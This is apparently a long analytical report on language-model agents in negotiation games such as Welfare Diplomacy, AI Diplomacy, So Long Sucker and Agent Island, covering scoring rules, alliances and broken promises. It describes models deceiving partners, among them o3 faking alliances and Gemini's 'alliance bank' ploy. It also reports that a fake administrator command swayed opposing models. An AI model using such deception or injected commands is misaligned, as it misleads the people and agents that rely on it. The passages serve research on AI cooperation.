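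Another weakness is that players may not want to carry out their threat to punish. In a Nash equilibrium, a player wouldn't gain by deviating if the others carried out their threat, but they might not want to do so once the deviation had happened. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if players would still want to follow their strategies at every point in the game, including after a deviation. Mukobi and colleagues say that theirs may not be, because a punisher might earn more Welfare Points by staying out of the fight.

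A player whose two centers are untouched earns two points a year if it remains disarmed, but only one if it builds a unit. It might earn the difference back by capturing one of the deviator's centers, but it might also hope that the other four will punish the deviator instead. Near the end of the game, even a successful punisher gains little, because a unit built in the second-to-last winter can at best break even. If the deviator expects its neighbors to reason this way, the threat of punishment will not stop it. The language models that Mukobi and colleagues tested often failed even to defend themselves, let alone punish a deviator.

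The theorem also covers only one deviator at a time. Two players could agree to keep their armies while the other four disband. By the route described above, each of the two could seize one home center and one neutral center in the first year. Only two of their victims would still have a home center to build in, compared with at least four against a lone deviator. Mukobi and colleagues do not analyze this case, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in alliances because two-player alliances are common in Diplomacy.

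The theorem therefore shows only that, under a welfare rule, mutual disarmament can be in each player's interest if the others will punish a cheat and have enough time to do it.

### Two players and one neutral center

Even players who all want to disarm may disagree about who gets what first. Mukobi and colleagues show this by adding a seventh player to the toy map. This player's home center and another player's border the same neutral center, which only one of them can have.

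If A lets B take it and everyone disarms in the first winter, B has two centers and A has one. After ten years, B has 20 points and A has 10. If B gives way instead, the scores are reversed. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria (again except in a three-year game), and both are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would raise one player's score without lowering the other's. Each player prefers the outcome in which the other gives way.

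They can also fail to agree. If both keep moving into the shared center, their units block each other and neither gets in. Each then has one center and one unit, and earns nothing while the standoff lasts. Even the player who gave way would have earned a point a year. Mukobi and colleagues want tests of cooperation to include this kind of bargaining problem because it can distinguish agents that find a compromise from agents that are merely peaceful.

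*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* uses a similar example. Two imaginary countries discover oil in the desert between them. Each wants to annex the desert but fears the war that would follow if both insisted.

A and B could take turns holding the shared center. Suppose B holds it for the first five years. In the fifth winter A builds a unit, moves into the center the next year, and then disbands the unit. B would finish with 15 points and A with 14, so the handover would lower their combined score by only one point. But B would have to let A's unit in, and after five years B would have a strong reason to break that promise.

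B could more simply keep the center and give A five points, leaving them with 15 each, but the rules do not allow this. Mukobi and colleagues considered letting players trade Welfare Points directly, but left the option out after mixed reactions from the Diplomacy players they consulted. They also rejected weighting points differently by year and letting players give up points to build more units than they have centers. Point trading would probably make bargains easier to reach, which could be an advantage if a researcher wants agents to succeed, or a drawback if the aim is to see how they cope with a hard problem.

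Similar disputes are likely on the real map. Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece are neutral centers in the southeast, and Austria, Russia, Turkey and Italy can each make a case for some of them. The 34 centers also don't divide evenly among seven powers. In the most equal division, six powers get five centers and one gets four, so that power scores ten fewer points than each of the others over ten years. Mukobi and colleagues gave the smaller share to Italy, but they could have chosen another power. Seven real negotiators would have to decide among themselves who gets it.

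### What experienced players expected

Before running their experiments, Mukobi and colleagues posted the proposed rules on Reddit, two websites for online Diplomacy and several Discord servers. They asked twelve questions, such as how likely it was that all seven players would agree early on and never deviate, and offered small prizes for the most insightful answers. The players who replied had not played the variant, so their answers are informed guesses.

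They expected alliances to be steadier than in the standard game. One wrote that the rules would increase the incentive to cooperate, share points and agree to disarm. Immediate disarmament is best in the toy game, but they predicted that players would build up their forces and expand in the early years, much as they do now, because more centers are worth having under either rule. They expected agreements to disarm in the middle of the game and most of the disbanding near the end.

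The respondents thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would reach an early agreement and stick to it. They also doubted that disbanding every unit would be a good strategy, and they still expected betrayals late in the game. This fits well with the arithmetic above. Players who keep some units for safety until the last few years can use them in a final attack that leaves the victims little time to respond.

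Some respondents worried about stalemate lines, which are chains of positions that a defender can hold against any attack. A country behind such a line could disband its spare units and, as one respondent put it, "farm welfare points for the rest of the game" without caring what anyone else did. An alliance that controlled 17 centers and needed only ten units to hold its line would earn seven points a year in complete safety. It would have no need to trust the players on the other side and no reason to negotiate with them.

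Mukobi and colleagues raise a similar objection to scoring by the square root of centers, under which players could sit still behind full armies. The welfare rule does better, because units on the line still lower a player's score and both sides would earn more if they could agree to remove them. How much better it does depends on the map, since players lose less by refusing to trust one another when a safe position requires fewer units.

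The respondents also expected the variant to help England, France, Russia and Turkey most, to hurt Austria and Germany, and to give defense a slight advantage over attack. They thought a longer game would leave more time for fighting before players turned to collecting points, but would also strengthen alliances in the middle years. Most did not expect the game to be boring, though they saw a slight chance that perpetual peace would make it so.

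These predictions are most useful as a list of things to look for in the records of play, such as when players disband units, whether attacks cluster near the end and which countries do well. They cannot serve as a benchmark for human skill. Mukobi and colleagues count the lack of experienced human players as a disadvantage of Welfare Diplomacy, since the strongest programs for the standard game learned much from records of human games.

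## Running games with a single winner: how agents' alliances end

Most recent experiments with negotiating language models use games that only one player can win, which gives allies a reason to break their alliance before the end. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how models behave when they must choose whether to stay allied.

### A promised draw in AI Diplomacy

Each game of AI Diplomacy, Every's 2025 series, seated seven of the 18 models. The rules that Every published name only one way for a game to end: the first power to own 18 supply centers wins. According to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was by far the most successful model in 15 runs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won once. (Firstpost calls the winner "ChatGPT 3.0," but Every's list of players includes o3 and no model of that name.)

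In one of these games, Anthropic's Claude started as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 persuaded Claude to change sides, with a four-way draw as the goal. o3 then betrayed Claude, eliminated it and won.

The official rulebook lets survivors agree to a draw, but Every's rules don't mention one. Unless the software allowed draws anyway, o3 offered Claude a result that the game could not produce. Draws are common in ordinary Diplomacy, and models have probably read about them in training, so Claude may have found the offer reasonable and o3 may have believed a draw was possible. Firstpost reports that in another episode o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany, but the article cites no such entry about the draw.

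Under the published rule, a power that survives to the end with ten centers but doesn't win gets the same score as one that loses its last center in 1903. Claude would therefore have gained nothing by staying loyal to Gemini if Gemini had then won. If a four-way draw had been possible and each survivor had scored 1/4, Claude would have had something to gain from peace.

An agent that prefers peace therefore gives up its only chance of success under this rule. It also makes winning easier for others, because a neighbor that trusts it can leave their shared border unguarded, use its units elsewhere and attack the peaceful agent last. Every (2025) reported in its newsletter that the Claude models kept preferring peace even when it meant certain defeat. This is poor play if the only aim is to win, but the behavior alone does not show whether the models misunderstood that aim or whether a tendency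 from training outweighed it.

The newsletter also describes long alliances that one side was faking. In one game, o3 played Italy and told Germany for more than 40 game years that it was an ally while working toward Germany's downfall. In another sequence, o3 led a coalition to stop Germany, which was close to winning, and secretly protected Germany from elimination, then changed course and won the game itself.

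Members of a coalition against a leader lose their common interest once the leader is no longer a threat. o3 may have protected Germany because a weakened Germany would keep the other members' units busy. However, Every chose these episodes as highlights and did not count how many alliances lasted or how they ended.

### What happened to promises

*Democratizing Diplomacy*, by some of the same people, measures more. In its main test, the tested model always played France, and Devstral-Small, a small open model, played the other six powers. Each tested model played 20 games with three rounds of negotiation per turn, and games stopped in game year 1925 if nobody had won.

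The researchers compared the models with this formula:

Game Score = Y_alive + SC + W × (Y_max − Y_win)

Y_alive is the year the player was eliminated, or the final year if it survived. SC is its number of supply centers at that point. W is 1 if the player won and 0 otherwise, so a winner gets an extra point for every year left before the limit. The table gives invented results, with years counted from 1900.

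| Result for France | Calculation | Game Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centers | 25 + 18 + 10 | 53 |
| Wins in 1925 with 18 centers | 25 + 18 + 0 | 43 |
| Survives to 1925 with 17 centers | 25 + 17 | 42 |
| Survives to 1925 with 5 centers | 25 + 5 | 30 |
| Loses its last center in 1910 | 10 + 0 | 10 |

This score rewards survival as well as victory. A late victory earns only one point more than surviving with 17 centers, and a weak power that stays alive scores much higher than one that falls early. Two allies could both score well by protecting each other until 1925. But the researchers use the formula to compare models, while the object of the game is still to reach 18 centers, so a model could get a respectable score for a game it didn't win.

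The researchers used the two language-model judges described earlier to study the promises of four models, each of which played eight games as France. The promises fell into four types: defense (such as nonaggression pacts), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offense (joint attacks) and support for another player's units. The table shows the share of each type that the models broke.

| Model | Defense | Neutrality | Offense | Support |
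|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Average betrayal rates ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The two models broke promises of joint attacks about equally often. The main difference was in defense and neutrality promises, which Kimi K2 broke more than twice as often as Gemini did.

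All four models broke promises to attack together or give support much more often than promises to leave someone alone. Duffy and colleagues see this as a sign that models understand strategic cost and break the promises that would limit them most. The difference could also arise because a model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while a botched support order counts as a broken promise.

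The models also broke promises to their neighbors more often than promises to other powers. The win condition could help explain this, because a neighbor is a useful ally early on and later owns the centers that are easiest to reach. In one game, Kimi K2, playing France, demanded that Italy pull its armies back. Italy complied, but France invaded anyway in spring 1908.

As a power grew, its relationships usually got worse. The models' ratings of one another mostly started neutral and moved toward the extremes as the game went on. Except for Claude Opus 4, the models rated other powers much lower as they themselves gained centers. This fits a race to 18 centers, in which a large power needs its allies' help less and their territory more. But a large power has usually already attacked more of its neighbors, which would also make them enemies.

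o3 managed to stay on good terms with others while building a large military. The researchers wondered whether those friendships held it back by making it reluctant to take centers from allies, so they repeated the test without messages. With messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by only 0.65 points on the Game Score, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.79). Without messages, its lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). This is consistent with the idea that negotiated obligations cost o3 something. It's hardly proof, because the researchers tested each gap separately and not whether the two gaps differed, and removing messages also takes away any advantage that Kimi K2 gained by talking.

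Changing the instructions had a large effect even though the win condition stayed the same. Many models wasted turns ordering their units to hold, so the researchers wrote three increasingly aggressive prompts. The first instructed models to support their own attacks before those of allies. The last told them that holding never wins and that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards." Mistral Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% under the original prompt to 24.1% under the last. Devstral-Small, playing France, won three of ten games with the original prompt and nine of ten with the last.

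Another experiment used a game set in 1920 in which every power regarded Turkey as an enemy. A model playing Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve its standing with the other powers, all played by Mistral Small. Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness achieved very little. Lies and sincere apologies worked better, and so did a fake administrator command telling the other player to obey. Since Mistral Small was the only target, the result may not hold for stronger models. But it suggests that some agents change their minds about an enemy for reasons that have little to do with whether an alliance would benefit them.

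### Alliances made to be broken in So Long Sucker

*So Long Sucker: AI Deception, "Alliance Banks," and Institutional Lying* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports on 162 games from January 2026 of the four-player chip game described earlier. The players were Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and the games included 15,736 decisions.

According to the post, GPT-OSS won more often than Gemini in short games and less often in long ones. When each player started with three chips, a game took about 17 turns, and GPT-OSS won 67% of the time against 9% for Gemini. With seven chips, a game took about 54 turns, and GPT-OSS won 10% of the time against 90% for Gemini. The post concludes that short tests underestimate how well a model can deceive.

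The project's results page, *Deception Scales*, indicates that the games in this comparison differ in chat as well as length. The short-game figures of 9% and 67% come from silent games, while the long-game figures of 90% and 10% come from games with chat. The following table compares short and long games under the same chat condition.

| Condition | Gemini, 3 chips | Gemini, 7 chips | GPT-OSS, 3 chips | GPT-OSS, 7 chips |
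|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 9.3% | 70.0% | 67.4% | 20.0% |
| With chat | 34.9% | 90.0% | 32.6% | 10.0% |

Gemini did much better in longer games, with or without chat. In the short games with chat, the two models were about even, so GPT-OSS had no early lead to lose. Gemini won 70% of the long games in silence, where it could not have misled anyone with words. It may have been better at keeping track of them. One reader who tried the game complained that Kimi K2 kept making up who held which chips, and the post's author agreed that it struggled with this. Judging by the percentages, there were probably few long games, perhaps ten of each kind.

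The win condition was the same in every game, so it cannot explain the reversal, but it does explain why a player would propose an alliance it planned to break. In one example, a model wrote privately that it should join Blue to eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, but told Yellow publicly that they could both win. The project counted 107 such contradictions between private notes and public messages, 41 of them by Gemini.

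That count may be unreliable, because *Deception Scales* lists nine private contradictions for GPT-OSS, which never used the private channel. Proposing alliances did not win games. GPT-OSS made 156 proposals and Gemini made only 23.

In its most elaborate scheme, Gemini offered to hold another player's chips for safekeeping in what it called an "alliance bank" and return them later. It eventually announced that the bank was closed. Chips do not count toward victory, and De Carufel and Jerade note that a player can win with none left. But a player without chips risks elimination, so a partner that had handed over its chips depended on Gemini to stay in the game. Gemini had no reason to help once it no longer needed that partner.

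The scheme disappeared when Gemini played against three copies of itself. In 16 such games, the models never mentioned a bank, but they referred 377 times to a "rotation protocol" for taking turns fairly. The LessWrong post interprets this as Gemini exploiting weaker models and cooperating with equals. It adds that each copy won about 25% of the games, but four identical players should each win about that often even if they constantly cheat one another. The change in language is better evidence, and it shows that a rule with one winner does not always lead to this kind of deception, though copies of a model may also agree easily because they tend to make and accept the same proposals.

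A reader of the post objected that a game can require betrayal without requiring lies. Players could, for instance, offer a deal with a stated chance of betrayal. Skilled players might also learn to keep their word early and believe nobody near the end. In that case, more honest play would not mean longer alliances.

The schemes also seem to have worked mainly on other models. In a follow-up with 605 human players, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that humans won 88.4% of games against AI opponents. The follow-up attributes Gemini's 70% win rate in complex games to its use of fake institutions, but that figure comes from the silent complex games.

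### Pacts that run out of outsiders in Agent Island

*Agent Island*, published in May 2026, describes a game similar to the television contest *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous names. In each round, every player chooses another for a private conversation and makes a speech, and then the players vote in secret to eliminate one of them. After five rounds, the five eliminated players choose the winner from the two who remain.

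The study ranks 49 models by skill across 999 games but does not measure how long pacts last. The evidence about pacts comes from excerpts of one sample game, in which players agreed not to vote for each other. The table follows three of these agreements, using the players' labels.

| Pact | When it began | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| XTFR and ZJLW | Round 1 | XTFR voted against ZJLW in round 5, with three players left |
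| FDDZ and QSZX | Round 1 | Other players eliminated QSZX in round 3 |
| PXBB and QSZX | Round 3, by QSZX's account | PXBB voted against QSZX in the same round |

At first, XTFR and ZJLW agreed only to spare each other for one round and to vote against whoever gave the weakest speech. They later renewed the pact, with an exception for evasive or chaotic behavior. Such a pact is easy to keep while there are outsiders to vote against. By round 5, only XTFR, ZJLW and PXBB remained, and XTFR had made no-vote agreements with both of the others. Players cannot vote against themselves, so XTFR had to vote against one of its partners. XTFR and PXBB both voted against ZJLW.

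XTFR later explained that its standards mattered more than its relationships and that ZJLW's last speech had been slightly weaker. That may be how it chose between its two partners, but the rules had already forced it to vote against one of them. FDDZ kept its pact with QSZX to the end, and voted against ZJLW because it saw ZJLW as central to the group targeting QSZX.

PXBB won the game even though, by QSZX's account, it had broken a pact within a round. The five eliminated players could have punished it in the final vote, but their only alternative was XTFR, which had voted against four of them, compared with PXBB's three. Eliminated players' power to retaliate does little to protect a pact if every possible winner has betrayed people.

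Jury votes depend on more than pacts. Across all the games, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider than models from other providers were. The models also had no real stake in winning. The study's game logs are public, so a researcher could count how often players kept no-vote pacts and test whether they broke more of them as the group shrank.

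### What the win condition does not explain

None of these projects includes matched games in which the same models, with the same software, could win together. They compare long games with short ones, games with chat and without it, one prompt with another, or familiar opponents with strangers. Those comparisons can show that something besides the win condition matters, but not how much longer an alliance would last if the win condition changed.

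Games that allow only one winner can still differ in how they score players who don't win. Under AI Diplomacy's published rules, survivors with fewer than 18 centers get nothing. In a version of Diplomacy from the AI company Softmax, a power with 18 centers also wins outright, but if no one gets there by the turn limit, each player scores its share of the centers. Under Softmax's scoring, a player has a reason to keep its centers even when it can no longer win, and may be less willing to give them up for an ally.

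The way the software presents the game can also affect alliances. In *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, Duffy (2025) recalls that early versions gave the models long tables of territories and possible moves, and they responded with random and often illegal actions. The team rewrote the description in plain text and added private diaries and the ratings of other players. An alliance in the first version could have ended simply because neither partner understood the board.

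Humans are sometimes less reliable partners than language models in competitive games. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a conquest game in which players negotiate privately and race to be the first to reach a secret objective. The project included more than 1,100 games, some of which pitted people against AI agents. The humans were significantly less reliable than the agents at keeping deals. They also bargained harder, accepting 56.3% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the agents. The difference in reliability suggests that the win condition alone doesn't determine whether partners keep their word.

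The same caution applies to comparisons with human Diplomacy players. Niculae and colleagues measured how often established friendships ended, while the betrayal rates in *Democratizing Diplomacy* measure how often individual promises were broken. A model could break several promises to an ally without ending the alliance.

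## Comparing standard and Welfare Diplomacy with the same models

None of the projects in the previous section tested the same agents both with and without a single winner. Mukobi and colleagues had done so in 2023, using one harness for standard Diplomacy and Welfare Diplomacy. They found that players took supply centers from each other far more often under the standard rules. Under the welfare rules, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 divided up the neutral centers, disbanded most of their units and left one another alone.

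### The setup

The researchers tested six models, all several generations behind those available in late 2026. Three were from OpenAI: GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5, and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The others were Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and smaller Claude Instant 1.2, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2.

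In each of the main games, one model played all seven powers with the same prompt (self-play). Games lasted ten years, except when the researchers varied the length, and each turn had three rounds of messages. Unlike the official rules, the harness allowed messages in winter, so the models could discuss disbanding units before doing so.

A ten-year game therefore takes about 630 calls to the model, not counting retreats and summaries. Most games used more than three million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Because of the cost, the researchers ran only five games per condition. They estimated 95% confidence intervals by resampling each condition's five results, so the intervals give only a rough idea of how much the games vary.

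The standard game used the same scaffolding, with the welfare instructions removed and nothing added in their place. The prompt describes the model as an expert playing Diplomacy as, say, Germany, and gives the number of years remaining, but it doesn't define winning, so the model has to rely on its training for that. Because the two conditions differ in wording as well as in rules, it is harder to tell what caused the difference in play.

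The comparison of the two games also uses only GPT-4, one of the six models. The researchers used it for their examples from standard games and for their check that the agents could play both versions. The scores for the other five models come from the welfare game.

### Centers taken from other players

Mukobi and colleagues count a supply center as stolen when one player takes it from another, so occupying a neutral center doesn't count. They ran both versions at several game lengths and found that players stole many more centers on average in the standard game. They give the averages only in a chart, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

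The agents were about equally competent at both games. The researchers measured basic proficiency as the average of three rates: how often the model's answer had the required format, how often its orders were legal, and what share of the 34 centers players owned. GPT-4 scored about the same under both sets of rules, so faulty orders alone are unlikely to explain why so few centers changed hands in the welfare game.

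The researchers use stolen centers as an indirect measure of the skills that undermine cooperation, such as deception and betrayal. But a player can take a center from an open enemy without betraying anyone, and two allies can stay loyal to each other while they divide a third player's territory. The count measures how much conquest took place, but not how long alliances lasted, which the researchers did not measure. The count would also include centers that a player gave away in a deal, though the models did not seem to make such trades.

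Disarmament can lower the count, because a player without units cannot take centers. It can also raise the count, because that player's own centers are easy to take. In self-play the first effect was stronger, because all seven players disarmed and no one could attack.

In the small number of standard games that the researchers examined, GPT-4's agents came into conflict much less than people typically do. The experiment therefore compares cautious play with almost pacifist play. Many of the models that Duffy and colleagues later tested were similarly passive under their original prompt. A model that fought harder in the standard game would leave more room for a welfare rule to reduce conflict, but it might also be less willing to disarm.

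### What GPT-4 wrote in each game

GPT-4's agents behaved similarly in all five welfare games examined. They took neutral centers, soon began disbanding units and did not rearm afterward. They very rarely tried to enter territory occupied by another player. They did not consider attacks in their private reasoning or propose alliances against anyone in their messages.

In one game, Italy opened by proposing peaceful coexistence to everyone, a nonaggression pact to Austria, and a demilitarized border to France. In the first winter of a game, France decided to disband its fleet in Brest, reasoning that this would signal good faith and earn points while leaving it an adequate defense.

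Some players disarmed later than others. In one example, Russia kept its units in the first winter because other powers surrounded it. In another, Germany built an extra army in Berlin that winter while France, Turkey and Austria each disbanded a unit. Germany assured its neighbors that the new army was for defense and disbanded a unit a year later. The neighbors' messages stayed friendly throughout.

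In one game, most units were gone by the winter of 1904. In a private review of the situation, England saw no threats and planned to continue as before. It did not consider rearming to exploit its neighbors' weakness, or what it would do if one of them rearmed.

The experienced players the researchers consulted thought a lasting early agreement among all seven powers was extremely unlikely, but GPT-4 agents came close to one. The players' prediction may still hold for games between people.

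The agents also bargained very little. In one game, Austria told Turkey that it planned to move toward Serbia and Bulgaria. Turkey replied that it wanted Bulgaria too, and Austria gave way at once. Bulgaria could have earned its owner up to ten points over the game, but Austria asked for nothing in return. The quick concession avoided a standoff that would have hurt both players, but it also means that these games provide little evidence of whether GPT-4 could settle a serious dispute over territory. The researchers designed the variant partly to test this.

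In the standard game, the agents began by identifying threats and possible allies. England received offers from France and Germany, each wanting help against the other. England wrote privately that it would play along with Germany for now while preparing for a surprise move if necessary. Other agents shared explicit plans with allies to attack a third player, supported each other's attacks and often tried to enter occupied provinces.

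They also described every aggressive move as defensive. In Fall 1902 of one game, Germany and England had allied against France, and Germany was about to take Brest with help from an English fleet. Germany told France in advance and justified the move by calling the French fleet in Brest a threat, although France starts every game with a fleet there. In another example, Austria told Russia that it was moving its army out of Galicia to leave a demilitarized zone, but it was sending that army into Ukraine, a Russian province, and moving a second army into Galicia behind it.

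These lies were not very skillful. Germany and Austria lied about their motives but told their victims where they were moving their armies, which gave the victims time to respond. A human player who planned to betray an ally would usually keep the target secret.

Agents in the welfare game also called their moves defensive, so that description alone is not good evidence of deceit. In one welfare game, France assured Germany that sending a fleet to the North Atlantic was merely defensive, even though the fleet would then be next to Liverpool, an English supply center. The agents' orders are better evidence, and they clearly differed between the two games. The researchers did not systematically code all the messages, so their examples show what kinds of messages GPT-4 wrote under each set of rules but not how often.

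### Nash welfare

To compare models in the welfare game, Mukobi and colleagues needed a single number for each group of seven players. They divided each player's total Welfare Points by the number of years in the game and multiplied the seven results together. This product is the Nash welfare. Its seventh root is easier to read, because it is back on the scale of points per player per year:

Root Nash welfare = (u₁ × u₂ × … × u₇)^(1/7)

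Here u₁ through u₇ are the seven players' average points per year. Root Nash welfare equals the ordinary average when all seven players earn the same and is lower when they don't. The table gives worked examples.

| Average points per year | Ordinary average | Root Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| All seven players earn 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Six earn 4.5 and one earns 1 | 4.00 | 3.63 |
| Six earn 4.67 and one earns 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
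| Six earn 5 and one earns 4 | 4.86 | 4.84 |
| Six earn 4 and one earns 3 | 3.86 | 3.84 |

The first three groups earn the same total of 28 points a year, but the score falls as one player's share shrinks, and it drops to zero if any player earns nothing. This makes the measure useful for detecting a group that prospers at one member's expense. But once one player is at zero, the score stays at zero even if all the others double their points.

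A player that scores zero in Welfare Diplomacy has usually had as many units as centers every winter and so never disarmed, because players keep the points they have earned even if they later lose all their centers. One player with zero gives the whole group a score of zero, however well the other six cooperate.

The fourth row shows the score of the disarming program described earlier, which the researchers used as an upper limit. The product for its seven powers is 5⁶ × 4 = 62,500, and the seventh root is about 4.84.

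In the fifth row, the players own the same centers, but each keeps one unit for the whole game, which lowers the score by a full point. Stealing a center has much less effect. If the players disarmed completely but France took one of Germany's five centers in the first year and kept it, the score would fall only from 4.84 to 4.81. A high root Nash welfare therefore mainly shows that the players disarmed and that nobody fell far behind. The count of stolen centers adds information because theft barely changes this score.

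### How the six models scored

GPT-4 had the highest root Nash welfare of the six models, and Claude Instant 1.2 had the lowest. Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than a program that chose possible actions at random. Mukobi and colleagues show the scores in a bar chart without printing the values, so readers can't get the exact gaps between models from the text.

The welfare rule probably explains part of why a language model could do worse than random play. A random player disbands some units by accident and earns points for it, while a model that builds an army to match its centers earns nothing. In a separate chart for Claude Instant, the researchers added a small constant to the scores because the near-zero values would otherwise have been hard to tell apart.

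Charts of units and centers over time show that the models reached their scores in different ways. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 steadily reduced their armies. Llama 2 gained no centers and then seemed to alternate between disbanding many units and rebuilding them, which suggests it was not following a consistent plan.

Even GPT-4 fell short of the upper limit, since its players disarmed gradually and every model left some neutral centers unclaimed. Both habits lower welfare. Suppose a power holds four centers and keeps three units in the first winter, two in each of the next two, one in the fourth and none after that. Over ten years it would average 3.2 points a year, compared with 5 for a power that took five centers and disarmed immediately. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a completely peaceful group can still miss out on a good deal of welfare.

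GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and Claude 2.0 did better than Claude Instant. The researchers suggest that cooperative capability may improve as models get larger, but they did not try to demonstrate it, citing the cost of running more games and the weaker models' lack of basic proficiency. The second reason seems to conflict with an appendix in which they describe all the models as highly proficient and see little difference between the stronger models and their faster versions. If the appendix is right, the weaker models could follow the format and write legal orders, and their low scores had more to do with strategy.

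*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reused the 2023 Diplomacy prompts with six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2.5. Its scores for social reasoning and team collaboration do not show whether newer models do better at Diplomacy, because they combine the Diplomacy results with results from Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. GPT-4o came first in both, with 83.3 and 34.3. The paper reports no separate games under standard rules. It does report that agents often failed to remember important events consistently in long games such as Diplomacy, which could make agreements hard to keep under either set of rules.

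### The effect of messages

Mukobi and colleagues also varied the number of message rounds per turn in the welfare game. Root Nash welfare tended to rise with the number of rounds, and it was significantly lower when the models could not exchange messages at all. The values again appear only in a chart. Basic proficiency was slightly higher with fewer messages, perhaps because the prompts were shorter, so trouble writing orders does not explain the lower welfare without messages.

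This supports the idea that the agents used messages to coordinate. But a model redrafts its orders in every round, so extra rounds also give it more chances to reconsider its moves, which might raise its score even if the messages were useless.

Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, provide a better test of whether the content of the messages matters. They mainly studied machine translation and used Welfare Diplomacy to see how translation errors affect cooperation. Google's gemma-4-31B, a much newer model than those in the 2023 experiment, played all seven powers. Each game lasted four years, with five rounds of messages per phase, and the researchers ran each condition five times. Players submitted orders only after the last round of messages, so they could not revise them between rounds.

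Mohammed and colleagues compared normal conversation with two controls. In one, the players exchanged no messages. In the other, they exchanged noise messages made up of a greeting, the sender's name, the turn and a random number. Nash welfare was highest with real messages, so the benefit did not come only from receiving text. The results appear in a chart without printed values, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

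One printed prompt from these games shows agents making a more detailed bargain than the one over Bulgaria in 2023. Austria and Turkey agreed in advance that Austria would take Serbia and Rumania and Turkey would take Bulgaria and Greece. In the first winter, each promised to stay at three units, and they called their Balkan border "frozen." Turkey had moved from Bulgaria to Greece in the fall, so it owned Greece but not Bulgaria. Austria did not take advantage of this in their messages that winter, and both discussed disbanding more units in later years.

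A four-year game leaves little time for such a plan. In the toy game described earlier, an attacker gains only when a power disarms two years before the end, which in a four-year game is the second winter. The real map may work differently, but agents that wait a year before disbanding could be disarming at a particularly risky time. The same model played every power and none was there to exploit the others, so good results in these games do not show that the timing was safe.

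The 2026 study included no standard Diplomacy games, so it cannot confirm that the welfare rule reduces conflict. Meaningful messages still raised welfare in its shorter games with a newer model.

### When "disarmament" becomes "armament"

In the translation experiments, England, Italy, Russia and Turkey communicated in English, while Germany, France and Austria used German, French or Arabic. One of five translation models translated messages between the two groups. The experiments included 75 games, five for each combination of language and translation model.

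Translation had little effect on average welfare or Nash welfare, but more on how often orders failed and how often several units tried to move to or hold the same province. Compared with games in a single language, coordination tended to be worse with translation into Arabic and French but better with German. The researchers link the German result to more formal wording in the translated messages.

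They also counted several kinds of translation error and calculated how strongly each correlated with a game's outcome. A correlation of 1 means the two rose together perfectly, and 0 means they had no linear relationship. The table gives three of the patterns.

| Change in translation | Cases | Correlation with failed orders | Correlation with conflicts | Correlation with Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
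| "Disarmament" became "armament" | 46 | 0.32 | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Abbreviations did not match | 2,216 | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.28 |
| Tone became more formal | 323 | −0.27 | −0.25 | 0.27 |

Only three of these correlations were statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. Armament errors correlated with both failed orders and conflicts, and mismatched abbreviations correlated with failed orders. In one armament error, a player wrote in English that it looked forward to working together on welfare and disarmament in the winter, but the Arabic translation said "armament." The recipient could have read a friendly proposal to reduce armies as an announcement of a military buildup.

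This could plausibly make a neighbor move units to the border, but Mohammed and colleagues stress that their findings are only correlations. A correlation of 0.34 accounts for about 12% of the variation in conflicts across games. Language could also explain some of the correlation. If the error was more common in Arabic, it would tend to occur in games where translation was already making coordination worse. The figure for failed orders isn't independent support, because a move that fails when two units block each other counts in both measures.

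The mistranslations were almost unrelated to welfare. This makes sense because the scoring rule counts only centers and units each winter. When two units try to enter the same empty province and both fail, both units survive and no center changes hands, so neither player loses points unless the move would have captured a center. A misunderstanding hurts welfare more if it leads players to keep their armies for another year, but there is little sign of this in the results.

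## Separating the scoring rule from the wording of the prompt

When Mukobi and colleagues compared standard Diplomacy with Welfare Diplomacy, they changed both the rules and the prompt instructions, which every player receives on every turn. The drop in captured centers could therefore have come from the scoring, the way the prompt described it, or both.

### What changed besides the score

| | Standard game | Welfare game | What the difference could explain |
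|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Only a solo victory counts | Centers minus units, every winter | Players disband because each unit costs a point a year |
| End of the game | 18 centers or the final year | The final year only | Nobody races for 18 centers |
| Winter rule | Players remove only excess units | Players may disband any unit | Only welfare agents can choose to disarm |
| Goal in the prompt | None | Maximize your own total | Players stop measuring themselves against rivals |
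| Meaning of points | None | Investment in citizens' welfare | Players see peace as good government |
| Advice | None | Disbanding may pay if alliances are strong | Players disband because the prompt suggested it |

The payoffs alone could explain much of the difference. An agent playing only for points would disband units whenever that seemed safe, whatever the prompt called the points. The winter rule may also matter, since the standard agents could not have disarmed even if all seven had tried.

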